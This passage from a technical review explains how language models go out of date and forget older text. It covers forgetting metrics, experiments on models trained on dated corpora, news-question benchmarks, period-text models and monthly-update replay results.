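The plain averages are 60.2 on the diagonal, 66.4 below it and 27.6 above it. Every version from the second onwards does best on its own period, but the backward average is still higher than the in-distribution average. This is because the diagonal includes the weak first version's score of 38.7, while the backward entries all come from later, stronger versions.

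Garg and colleagues noticed this kind of distortion and added a revised score that subtracts E(i, i), the version's result on its own period. The revised backward score here is −4.1, so a version does about 4 points worse on older periods than on its current one. They cite Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues for the revision, but the formula in that work subtracts E(j, j), which gives +16.4 on this grid because later versions are much better at period 1 than the version that had just learned it.

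Both numbers are correct. The −4.1 compares two periods for one version, so it also depends on which period's photographs are harder to match. The +16.4 compares two versions on the same period, so differences in difficulty don't affect it, but most of the gain probably comes from further training of a model that started out weak. Regret avoids both problems, but it requires a reference model and doesn't distinguish forgetting from never having learned. Diagnosing forgetting therefore requires both regret and change since learning.

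### The same subtraction in separately trained models

The formula E(i, j) − E(j, j) also appears in research without any updates. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model on each year's web text. They write L(s, t) for the loss, which is the log-perplexity, of the model from year s on test text from year t, and define

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

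Thomas and colleagues subtract the second term, which comes from the model trained on the test year's own text, to correct for differences in difficulty between test years. A weak starting score is less of a danger here because all their models have 411 million parameters and the same training budget, so models for early years are trained as much as models for late years. But if one year's crawl were unusually poor, the model trained on it might do badly even on its own year, which would make all the other models look better on that year.

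Excess loss in a backward cell shows how well training on text from 2020, for example, can replace training on text from 2014. It does not measure forgetting, because none of these models was trained starting from another. Excess loss also provides no in-distribution score, because L(t, t) − L(t, t) is zero.

Another possible baseline is the model before any updates. *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (Yıldız, Punia and colleagues, 2024) further trained models from the GPT-2 family on 159 subject areas, one after another, and subtracted the original model's perplexity on each area from the updated model's. In the four-period example, this means subtracting the never-updated model's backward score of .070 from the other scores. Training on new data alone is then .012 worse than not updating, and replay is .050 better. This baseline suits a developer who wants to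 know whether updating helped on older text. It cannot separate forgetting from learning, because gains on periods 2 and 3 offset losses on period 1.

Yıldız and colleagues subtract perplexities rather than their logarithms, which gives more weight to text that is hard to predict. A drop from 40 to 36 counts four times as much as a drop from 10 to 9, although both are reductions of 10%. With log-perplexity, the two drops would count the same.

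### What averaging over all gaps hides

Each backward score averages test periods just before the training date with much earlier ones. In the worked example, splitting the backward regrets by distance from the training date shows a difference between the methods that can't be seen in the averages.

| Method | One period back | Two periods back | Three periods back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
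| New data only | .053 | .095 | .140 | .082 |
| With replay | .020 | .020 | .020 | .020 |
| Never updated | .093 | .060 | .020 | .070 |

As the test text gets older, the model that forgets gets worse, while the model that was never updated gets better because the text is closer to the only period it knows. Their averages are close, but a developer could use these opposite trends to tell the two problems apart without computing change since learning.

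The average can even have the wrong sign for part of the range. When Yıldız and colleagues put similar subject areas next to each other and averaged over all earlier areas, the updated models never did better than the original one. Sorting the results by distance showed that the updated models did better on areas up to about 30 steps back, but losses on more distant areas had cancelled out this improvement in the average. Those steps are between subjects rather than dates, but an average over time gaps could hide a change of sign in the same way.

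Forward averages can also hide how much accuracy falls over longer gaps. For one method that Lin and colleagues tested, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the diagonal and 88.5% above it, which suggests a modest decline. But the version trained on the first of their ten labelled periods fell from 90% on that period to 82% on the last, which matters to someone who keeps a model for a decade. For someone who replaces a model every year, the average one period ahead is more relevant, and it was still 90.5%.

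The averages also depend on how many periods the test covers. In a square grid with T equally spaced periods, the average distance between training date and test period, over all forward or all backward entries, is (T + 1)/3, or 1.7 periods when T is four and 3.7 when T is ten. Removing period 4 from the new-data-only example, both as a training date and as a test period, improves the backward score from .082 to .070 and the forward score from .130 to .117, even though the remaining entries are unchanged. Forward scores from a four-year benchmark and a ten-year benchmark are therefore not comparable, even if both use regret.

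Scores at a fixed gap avoid this if the periods are the same length. Lin and colleagues use next-domain accuracy, the average of the entries just above the diagonal, where each version is tested on the period right after its training date. In the worked example, the corresponding regrets are .090 for new data only, .100 with replay and .153 without updates.

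## Models trained once, tested on later and earlier text

Much of the evidence on how models go out of date comes from training a model on text up to some date, then testing it on text from other periods without updating its parameters. Later work builds on a 2021 experiment in which Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much worse a model predicts articles written after its training text ends.

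### Two training sets of equal size

The team trained two models of the same design, each with 287 million parameters. The first model's training text ended in September 2017. For the second, the control, they collected the same amount of text, working backwards from the end of 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019, which the team had kept out of both training sets. They repeated the experiment on two collections of news, WMT and the much larger CustomNews, and on abstracts from the preprint archive arXiv.

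| Collection | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, text to September 2017 | Gap | Share of the control's text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| arXiv | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Without the control, the researchers could only have compared the older model's perplexity across months, such as January 2018 and December 2019. That comparison is unreliable because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity regardless of the model's training data. Dividing by the control's perplexity on the same month removes most of this effect. The training sets also needed to be the same size, since a control with two extra years of text would probably have done better from the additional training alone.

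The gap is larger in collections where more of the control's text comes from the test years, and Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to this. More than a third of the CustomNews control's text dates from 2018 and 2019, because that collection had grown quickly. The 16% therefore partly reflects how much recent text the older model missed, and doesn't show that news in CustomNews goes out of date faster than news in WMT.

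The gap widened over the two test years in all three collections. To look further ahead, the team trained 11 models on equally large sets of text, with end dates six months apart going back to September 2012. Perplexity on text from 2018 and 2019 kept rising as the training text got older. The team found the same pattern with earlier test years and with German news, where the gap was 15.2%.

### Names, numbers and new words

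The older model's disadvantage grew fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The names it predicted badly included "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi", people whose place in the news changed during the test years. Its disadvantage was smaller on each common noun, but common nouns are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. Its predictions worsened faster for text on politics and sport than for text on lifestyle.

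Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 "emerging" words, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern". Each appeared at least 50 times in the test articles and was either missing from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words and 22 on all words. Some of that difference comes from how the words were chosen, since any model does badly on words it has hardly seen, but it shows that the average can hide poor predictions of new words.

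When an emerging word first appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. At its second appearance, perplexity fell to 76 if the first was still within the stretch of text the model could use, because the model could copy the word. Otherwise, it rose to 2,719. A model can therefore predict a new name quite well a sentence after it first appears, without any change to the model's parameters.

### A larger model and a running update

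The DeepMind team then trained a model with 448 million parameters on the same older text. It had 5.5% lower perplexity than the smaller one, but its disadvantage grew just as fast over the test years. By late 2019, the smaller control did better than it on both news collections. Two models provide little evidence about the effect of size, and both are tiny by current standards. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider range, 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that a mismatch in dates hurt the larger model more. Neither result suggests that scale alone keeps a model current.

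Updating the model during the test helped more. The team went through the articles in date order, scoring the older model on each one before briefly training it on that article. Perplexity fell from 22.45 to 22.17 on WMT and from 21.33 to 20.72 on CustomNews, closing about a fifth of the gap to the control in each case. On emerging words in WMT, it fell by 40%, from 110 to 66.

On arXiv, the updated model reached 20.98 and overtook the control after only about a week's worth of abstracts. A week of abstracts contains little new science, so part of this gain probably came from a closer fit to the style and mix of subjects. However, the updated model did worse than the original on text from 2007 to 2017, and the gap widened for older years.

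### Why later text is harder than earlier text

Lazaridou and colleagues mainly tested models on text later than their training data. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) tested a model for English tweets on both earlier and later text. They trained it on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then on 4.2 million more every quarter until the end of 2021, and kept each version. They measured performance with a variant of perplexity in which the model predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

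The early-2020 version did 13.7% worse on tweets from late 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter. The later tweets may be harder to predict, so it is safer to compare two versions on the same tweets. On tweets from late 2021, the early-2020 version scored 5.14, 15% worse than the late-2021 version's 4.46 (lower is better). On tweets from early 2020, the late-2021 version did slightly better than the early-2020 version, scoring 4.47 against 4.52.

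Loureiro and colleagues point out that the later version had also trained on more tweets, so this is not a fair test of direction. In their one check on the effect of quantity, doubling the tweets from the third quarter of 2021 improved the score on the fourth quarter from 4.565 to 4.534, while training on fourth-quarter tweets improved it to 4.463. The extra third-quarter tweets gave about 30% of the benefit of the fourth-quarter tweets.

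In work from October 2026, Thomas and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, 8.2 billion tokens from a single year of one of three filtered versions of Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). They measured excess loss, which compares each model with the one trained on the test year. In all three datasets, excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between training and test years widened. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year than when it came after. For example, a model trained on 2014 tends to have higher excess loss on text from 2020 than a model trained on 2020 has on text from 2014.

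The researchers attributed this to time moving in only one direction, but they ran no experiment to test the cause. More training can't explain it here. Several other explanations remain. The first is that later text contains much of the earlier text, but earlier text can't contain later text. People in 2020 still wrote about 2014, and a web crawl from 2020 includes many pages that had been online for years.

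If a new name makes up 1% of all names in the 2020 text, and the 2014 model gives it a probability of one in a million, this raises the 2014 model's log-perplexity on that text by about 0.08, averaged over all names. The 2020 model reserves 1% of its probability for a name that never appears in the 2014 text, which raises its log-perplexity there by only 0.01. Old names disappear more slowly than new ones arrive, so the model from the earlier year has the larger increase more often. If the two rates were equal, the results in the two directions would even out again.

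Another possibility is that later crawls are simply better training material. Write the loss of a model from year s on text from year t as

L(s, t) = d(t) + q(s) + g

where d(t) is the difficulty of the test year, q(s) is a general penalty for poor training text, and g is the cost of the distance between the years. Assume that g is the same in both directions, and zero when the years match. Excess loss is then q(s) − q(t) + g one way and q(t) − q(s) + g the other. If g is .05 and the earlier year's text is worse by .02, the two values are .07 and .03. The distance costs the same both ways, yet the results look asymmetric, and a modest difference in quality counts twice. Averaging the two directions recovers g.

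The researchers also found that the filters' quality scores stayed nearly constant over the years in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and changed materially in Nemotron-CC only in its last two years. This is evidence against a general improvement in the text, at least one that automatic filters can detect. But coverage did change in 2017, when Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of a million popular websites, and the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. Text from 2020 therefore includes kinds of sites that are missing from the training data of a 2014 model, while the training data of a 2020 model probably covers most kinds of site that existed in 2014.

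Repeating the comparison with only years after 2017 would show how much coverage matters, and sorting pages by the date they were written would show how much old pages in new crawls matter. The overlap between later and earlier text seems the most likely main cause, because it would affect every pair of years in every corpus. AI-written text is a less likely cause, because its estimated share rises sharply only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, well after the drift in the corpora began.

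### From perplexity to tasks

Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean worse answers, so Longpre and colleagues tested models on tasks. They pretrained models on Common Crawl snapshots from different years, then trained each one further on examples of a task and tested it on data with known dates. Scores fell when the test data was newer or older than the pretraining text, and the further training did not make up the difference. The researchers warn that an old test can therefore favour an old model over a new one.

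*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) found no such pattern for tweets. Its tasks were to classify a tweet's topic, find the names in it and identify who or what a name refers to. Labelled examples from the test period improved name-finding by an average of 3.5% in models whose pretraining text covered that period and by 3.8% in the others. The first group should have gained much less if recent pretraining text had solved the problem. The effect of the text's date evidently depends on how much recent knowledge a task needs, and sorting tweets by topic may not need much.

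### News questions before and after the cutoff

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, the set of news questions that Öncel and colleagues used. Its sources are CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. A program chooses six articles a day, three at random and three on the day's main topics. A language model summarizes each article and drops those without new events. For each remaining article, it writes two true-or-false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and two multiple-choice questions, each with three invented wrong options. Another pass scores the questions on seven criteria, such as a clear date and an answer that nobody could have known for certain before publication, and keeps those with at least 13 of 14 points.

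The researchers tested eight models on 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Over the five years, average closed-book accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. Five of the models had a declared cutoff, so the researchers could measure their decline separately before and after it. The table gives the average change in accuracy from one year to the next, in percent.

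| Model | Declared cutoff | True-or-false, before | True-or-false, after | Multiple-choice, before | Multiple-choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77 | −12.41 | −6.26 | −11.78 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83 | −1.96 | −4.23 | −18.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33 | −3.43 | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −1.95 | −6.50 | −2.21 | −1.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −1.41 | −3.68 | −4.46 | −4.07 |

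The decline is steeper after the cutoff in only six of the ten comparisons. Dai and colleagues emphasize these steeper declines, such as GPT-4's on multiple-choice questions. Some of the periods are short. Gemma's cutoff, for example, leaves five months of questions.

The decline before the cutoff is more interesting, because the models' training text covered those events. One reason the researchers give is that training text contains little coverage of recent news. This is plausible because people keep writing about an event for years, and a model with a cutoff in April 2023 was trained on only the first few weeks of coverage of events in March 2023.

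Accuracy started falling faster around September 2021 for all the models, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suspect that many training collections contain more text from before that date than after it. But the questions may also have become harder, which would make accuracy fall faster too, and there is no reference model to distinguish between the two explanations.

Another of their tests makes a change in the questions seem more likely. When the researchers placed the source article before the question, accuracy rose to around 90% for most models, but for most it still declined over the years. They take this as a sign that the models' internal representations of language are out of date. Missing facts are very unlikely to be the cause, since the article contains the answer. But Lazaridou and colleagues found no loss in a similar test with a model that was one year out of date,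 and a gradual change in the articles or questions would explain the decline at least as well.

Refusals lower some of the scores because the researchers counted them as wrong answers. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, often declined to answer and got only 36% of the true-or-false questions right in 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores still fell over time when the researchers left refusals out.

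### What retrieval changed

In another test, a search program added the five best-matching articles from the researchers' news archive to each question. It never used articles from the day of the event or later, and the researchers could also set an earlier cutoff. Mixtral did better with more recent articles, and its accuracy dropped as soon as the questions went past the cutoff. Its refusal rate on true-or-false questions fell from 14–28% to 3–15%.

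Other models gained less. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the articles than without them, probably because it already had most of the useful information and the search added irrelevant text. Whatever the search limit, accuracy still fell over the years. The search used basic word matching, so these results are weak evidence of what a current assistant with a good search tool can do.

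### Knowing and forecasting

Daily Oracle words every question as a prediction, but questions about events before a model's cutoff test memory. The task changes from recalling events to predicting them at the cutoff, and plotting both kinds of question on one curve makes that change look like the decline of a single ability.

Questions about events after the cutoff differ a lot in what they test. One is how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 will cross. Astronomers calculate eclipse paths years ahead, so a model trained on older text could already know the answer. Another is which of four players will go on the injured list before a New York Mets game, which older text can't settle. A third is how Uber and Lyft will respond if Minnesota regulates their drivers' pay. Mixtral got this wrong by itself. When given articles published at least two months before the event, including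 one about an earlier threat by Uber to cut most of its service, it made a reasonable forecast and got the answer right.

The filter was supposed to remove questions like the one about the eclipse. Four people checked 60 of the questions, and their agreement on whether anyone could have known the answer beforehand was 0.02, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. (This measure can come out low when almost every rating is the same, so it may exaggerate the disagreement.)

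Models can also get multiple-choice questions right without knowing the answer. GPT-3.5 got 43% of the 2024 questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, even though those questions date from more than two years after its cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that some wrong options are less plausible than the real outcome because a language model wrote them.

A cleaner way to test knowledge is to have the model supply a single name, which is either right or wrong. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* does this in a 2025 test that lists US presidents in order and has the model fill in the next one. GPT-2 XL was right on all four elections before its cutoff and wrong on both later ones, answering "James Mattis" for 2024. Llama 3.2 3B was right on all five elections before its cutoff and wrong on the one after. The test covers only six elections, so it can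 show that a model's knowledge stops but not how gradually.

Forecasting researchers often compare a model's accuracy before and after a cutoff to find out whether it has memorized the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied this comparison to four leading models, using only questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs. Accuracy still dropped for all four, because a model has more information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones and forecasts nearby events better. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish between memorized answers, recent knowledge and forecasting skill. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a known cutoff or a matched control that has not seen the answers.

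Low forward performance can also have several causes. A low score on 2024 questions may mean that the model lacks that year's news, forecasts badly or was given hard questions. Giving the same questions to a similar model trained on 2024 text shows how much the missing text lowers the score. Lazaridou and colleagues used a control of this kind. The comparison does not show how much of the older model's remaining accuracy comes from knowledge and how much from good guessing.

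### Models trained only on old books and newspapers

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text, all meant to date from before 1931. They measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Perhaps a description of a 1965 event is already so unfamiliar to the model that a description of a 1995 event is not much more surprising.

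The filters were imperfect, and the model picked up some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. This leak probably makes the first decades after the cutoff look easier than they should. The descriptions may also differ in difficulty from decade to decade. The team could control for this using its model of the same design trained on modern web text.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used both models to test how well language models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. For a modern model, this tests backward performance over an unusually long distance. The 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records and schoolbooks, and each names a context, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". One form of the test compares the probability per token that a model gives to the authentic answer with the probabilities it gives to several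 wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the authentic answer had the highest probability per token.

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing to a brief | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, text before 1931, 13B | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin, 13B | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
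| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

The 1930 model has the best score in every column, ahead of a modern model more than five times its size. Much of this lead comes from style, because many of the wrong answers are modern prose, some of it written by language models. Modern models tend to assign such prose a higher probability than a real sentence from 1870. The last two rows support this explanation. Further training on period text raised the smaller Qwen model's gap-filling score from 8.6% to 36.2%, while its score on knowledge and inference fell slightly. The model seems to have learned the period's style but few new facts about it.

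The ranking reverses when models write their own answers and another model judges the content. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 on filling gaps, 71.4 on writing and 96.1 on knowledge, while the conversational version of talkie scored 6.3, 32.9 and 22.6. Astra is a far stronger model, and the two rankings cover different models because Underwood and colleagues could not test Astra by likelihood. Even so, a model that assigns low probability to old text may still be able to answer questions about the period, which seriously limits perplexity as a measure of backward performance.

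### Weak on the past without forgetting

The modern twin of talkie does worse on the nineteenth century than talkie itself because its developers trained it on web text that contained little from that period. They trained it only once, so later training could not have caused it to forget. The supply of old text is also limited. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a historical corpus of 54 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 29 trillion in TiC-LM's training set.

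Scarcity of text could also matter for the recent past. Thomas and colleagues gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 closed-book questions based on news articles from 2007 to 2020, all well before the models' release in 2026. Both did better on the later years, perhaps because there is more text online about 2020 than about 2007, or because the older questions are harder. The same models did worse on later years when predicting which papers a scientific article cites. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends testing every combination of training and test period, because the result from any single one can mislead.

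Newer text in the training data can also make a model worse at predicting old text, even when the data contains plenty of old text. For example, a sentence from a 2014 article might name the Governor of the Bank of England without giving the year. A model trained only on text from 2014 might give "Carney" a probability of 0.98, a surprise of 0.02. A model trained once on a mixture in which Bailey appears as Governor twice as often as Carney might give "Carney" 0.33, a surprise of 1.11. (Both probabilities are invented.) The second model's backward score is worse, although it may have stored both names with the right years. Adding "in 2014" to the sentence could be enough to make "Carney" its most probable answer.

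Such context affects real models. When Underwood and colleagues attached the wrong period and source to each question, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points. A test that gives the date can therefore detect knowledge that plain perplexity misses.

In TimeLMs, besides the quarterly versions, Loureiro and colleagues trained one model on all the tweets from 2020 and 2021 at once. On tweets from early 2020, this model scored 4.32 (lower is better), while the last quarterly version scored 4.47, which is 3% worse. The quarterly version that had just trained on those tweets scored 4.52, so the gap doesn't show forgetting. Later training improved the quarterly model's score on early 2020, but not to the level of the model trained on both years together.

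A model trained once has no earlier version to compare it with, and a poor score on earlier text may reflect the developer's sensible choice to use less old text. Thomas and colleagues trained some models on all available web text up to a given year and others on only the last five years. The models trained only on recent text usually predicted the following year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but not that year's arXiv papers. The researchers advise developers to keep old text but sample it less often as it ages.

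## Models updated month by month

A developer can keep a model current by training it further whenever new text arrives, but each update may overwrite older knowledge. Loureiro and colleagues made eight quarterly updates to a model trained on tweets. Li and colleagues simulated 113 updates, one for each Common Crawl dump after May 2013 up to July 2024, and compared the results with training a new model from scratch about every two years.

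### The experiment

Most of the models have 3 billion parameters. Each updated model first trained on 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 dump, then split the rest of its token budget equally among the 113 later dumps. Each update gets just under 1 billion tokens when the total budget is 220 billion, and about 2.9 billion when it is 440 billion. The first month gets half of the smaller budget or a quarter of the larger one because real developers have plenty of text at the start and would not wait years for a usable model.

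The alternative was a series of seven models trained from scratch, with text ending in May 2013, in January of every second year from 2015 to 2023, and in July 2024. Each drew equally on all the dumps available by its date and used as many tokens as the 220-billion-token run had used by then. Together they used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the longer updated run. Between retrainings, the newest model is the one in use, so it was roughly a year old on about half of the 12 dates at which Li and colleagues scored their models. The last of the seven is also the reference model for computing regret.

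### Learning rates, replay and penalties

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start of training and then lower it along a cosine curve, so the model changes a lot early on and little at the end. Here, training from scratch used a peak rate of 0.003. For the monthly updates, a peak of 0.0001, thirty times lower, worked best on new text, and the curve restarted every month. Below, "plain updating" means training on only the new month's text with this schedule.

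Raising the peak learning rate worsened every measure. At the 220-billion-token budget, a peak of 0.001 gave a backward regret of .197, compared with .072 for plain updating. A schedule that also lowered the peak from one month to the next reduced backward regret to .058 but raised in-distribution regret from .027 to .040, because the model forgets less but also learns less when its updates are smaller.

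Li and colleagues chose these settings using only the first ten updates, since a real developer cannot tune a method on text from the future. Over those months, backward regret was .002 for both schedules. Almost all of the forgetting came later, so researchers who run only a few updates could easily conclude that forgetting is not a problem. This may partly explain why Öncel and colleagues, who updated each of their models once, found so little net loss. The old pages in new crawls can't be the whole explanation, because the models given plain updating in TiC-LM also trained on such pages and still forgot after enough months.

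In deliberate replay, part of the training text for each update comes from earlier dumps. Li and colleagues mainly compared two mixtures. With half replay, the new month supplies half of the tokens and all earlier months share the other half equally. With equal-share replay, every month so far, including the new one, supplies the same number of tokens. In the last update of the 440-billion-token run, half replay takes about 1.5 billion tokens from the new month, July 2024, while equal-share replay takes 26 million.

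The remaining two methods add a penalty to the training objective. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes a model for giving different outputs from the previous month's version. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates which parameters matter most for predicting older text and penalizes changes to those more heavily. Both need extra memory, and in this experiment they increased the computation needed for the updates by about 30%.

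### Results on general web text

The table shows regret for the 440-billion-token runs and for the retrained series. Lower is better.

| Method | Backward | In-distribution | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | .082 | −.011 | .145 |
| Decaying schedule | .058 | −.002 | .148 |
| LwF penalty | .082 | −.011 | .145 |
| EWC penalty | .055 | .011 | .152 |
| Half replay | .007 | .007 | .151 |
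| Half replay, decaying schedule | −.002 | .016 | .154 |
| Equal-share replay | .001 | .044 | .164 |
| Retrained series | −.003 | .037 | .163 |

The methods differ far more in how well they predict old text than in how well they predict future text. Backward regret varies by .085 across methods, or about 9% in perplexity, and forward regret by only .019. None of the methods can train on future text, so replay and penalties can do little to improve predictions of it. Both make those predictions slightly worse, replay because the model trains on less new text and penalties because they let the model change less.

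The averaging also exaggerates the contrast. A version from 2014 can be tested on ten years of future months, while a version from 2024 has almost none. Most forward entries therefore come from early versions, which had received few updates and had not yet diverged much. Most backward entries come from late versions, which had accumulated differences for a decade.

The backward score minus the in-distribution score shows how much performance on a month's text has changed since the model learned it, but only roughly, because the two averages weight the test months differently. For plain updating the difference is .093, which means perplexity on a month's text rises by about 10% after the model learns it. For half replay with the decaying schedule it is −.018, a slight improvement. LwF did no better than plain updating, and strengthening its penalty worsened all three scores.

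A version with a negative regret predicts a period better than the reference model does, but it may still have forgotten some of what it learned. Plain updating's regret of −.011 seems to come mostly from extra training, since the longer run passes the reference model's token total after 38 of its 113 updates. In the shorter run, plain updating had an in-distribution regret of .027, and no updated model had a negative regret on general web text.

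The −.003 of the retrained series must have another cause, since none of its models trained on more tokens than the reference model. The January 2015 model trained on at least 110 billion tokens from less than two years of dumps, while the reference model trained on 220 billion from eleven years, so the January 2015 model had far more text from each month it covered.

Half replay with the decaying schedule nearly matches the retrained series on old text and beats it on the other two scores, with 62% fewer training tokens. The extra training matters here too, since half replay in the 220-billion-token runs scored .024, .042 and .167, worse than the series on all three. The saving applies only if the developer needs a usable model throughout the eleven years. A developer who only wants a model in July 2024 can train one from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half of what the longer updated run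 used.

### How much old text is enough

Li and colleagues also varied the share of new text in the 220-billion-token runs.

| New text in each update | Backward | In-distribution | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .072 | .027 | .161 |
| 90% | .039 | .029 | .162 |
| 70% | .028 | .035 | .164 |
| 50% | .024 | .042 | .167 |
| 30% | .022 | .052 | .170 |
| 10% | .022 | .066 | .175 |
| Equal share per month | .023 | .074 | .178 |

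Making a tenth of the mixture old text lowers backward regret by .033, two thirds of the largest reduction any of these mixtures achieved, and worsens the in-distribution score by only .002. Cutting new text from 50% to 10% lowers backward regret by another .002 but makes the in-distribution score much worse.

Equal-share replay does badly on new text because its shares are equal only within each update. In the longer training run, the second dump is used in all 113 updates and supplies about 12.6 billion tokens in total, while the last dump is used in only one and supplies 26 million. With half replay, the totals are about 7.7 billion and 1.5 billion, which is far less uneven. Garg and colleagues had recommended equal shares for their image models, which went through about a tenth as many updates, and the newest period's share never became so small.

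Another variant drew half of each update from the new month and the rest from earlier months, in groups of ten, with progressively less from older groups. It scored .037, .038 and .165, slightly worse on all three measures than a fixed 70% share of new text. This doesn't quite contradict Thomas and colleagues' advice to sample text less often as it ages. They judged training mixtures by how well models predict the following year, and forward regret is almost the same for the two variants here. The variant did worse mainly on old text, to which it deliberately gives less weight.

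### Where replay helps and where it hurts

The ranking changes on narrower subjects. The next table gives backward regret for the longer runs on accepted answers from two Stack Exchange sites (Mathematics and Stack Overflow) and on the NumPy and PyTorch manuals.

| Test | Plain updating | Half replay | Equal-share replay | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | .048 | .000 | −.025 | −.025 |
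| NumPy | .054 | .029 | .035 | .008 |
| Stack Overflow | .017 | .027 | .039 | .012 |
| PyTorch | −.020 | .020 | .106 | .035 |

Replay improves the first two and harms the others. The in-distribution and forward scores follow the same pattern, so replay isn't simply trading new knowledge for old. On PyTorch, it worsens predictions even of old manuals. Most of the text that replay brings back is older than the oldest of these manuals, and much of it predates PyTorch itself. NumPy dates from 1995, and older dumps contain more about it.

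In mathematics, contrary to the usual pattern, early versions predict later answers better than late versions predict early ones. With plain updating, forward regret is .013 and backward regret is .048. Li and colleagues found that dumps from before February 2016 were the most useful for these questions, so a model gets worse at them as its training moves further from those dumps. Changes in mathematics itself probably have little to do with it. A poor backward score can therefore come from a change in what the crawler collected, even when the facts of a subject hardly change.

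No single share of old text is best for every subject. Li and colleagues suggest making about half of the training text new, or slightly more, as a compromise that avoids very poor results on any subject. A developer who cares mostly about current software should probably use less old text.

### Why Wikipedia scores peak late

A model's score on a given month of Wikipedia often peaks years after it trained on that month's dump, even without replay. Plain updating therefore has lower regret on earlier Wikipedia months (.018 for changed passages) than on matching months (.026).

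Li and colleagues suspect that the copies of Wikipedia in the crawl lag behind the site itself. Such a lag would explain this result, since an edit made in January 2015 might not reach the training text until 2017. Later text can also help because other websites keep mentioning a new office-holder or a company's new name for years, and this test scores only proper nouns.

A third cause may be the amount of training, since a 2019 version was trained on many more tokens than a 2015 version and regret doesn't correct for this. Comparing a late version with one trained longer on the earlier dumps would show how much of the delay is due to late-arriving text.

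Replay makes little difference to backward regret on these changed passages. Half replay lowers it from .018 to .015, while the decaying schedule alone lowers it to .010. But on Wikipedia pages taken from the crawl, with every token counted, equal-share replay lowers backward regret from .029 to .003. Li and colleagues think the proper-noun test isolates lasting facts, whereas the crawl test also picks up things like changes in formatting. If so, part of the apparent forgetting on general web text is the model getting worse at predicting the formatting and wording of old pages, which would matter to few users.

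### Small models and standard benchmarks

The largest models in these experiments have 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. With plain updating on 220 billion tokens, backward regret was .079 for the 1-billion-parameter models and .072 for the 3-billion-parameter models, each measured against a reference model of the same size. The methods ranked similarly at both sizes, but these results are weak evidence of what would happen at hundreds of billions of parameters.

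All the dated results are perplexities, so they don't measure how many questions the models would answer wrongly. The training text consists only of English web pages, without the books, code collections and other curated sources that developers add. Li and colleagues estimated random variation from three runs of plain updating. That is enough to show that the large differences in forgetting are real, but some of the smaller ones remain uncertain.

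They also measured accuracy on 22 standard, undated tests of general knowledge and language understanding. The model retrained in July 2024 averaged 50.6%, plain updating 49.6% and half replay 50.1%. Half replay with the decaying schedule, the best all-round method on web text, averaged only 49.3%.

Part of this gap seems to come from the heavy initial training on May 2013 and not from the monthly updates. Li and colleagues trained the initial model, which scored 48.5%, on all 113 later months mixed together, and it reached 49.9%, still short of 50.6%.

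### Choosing which pages to replay

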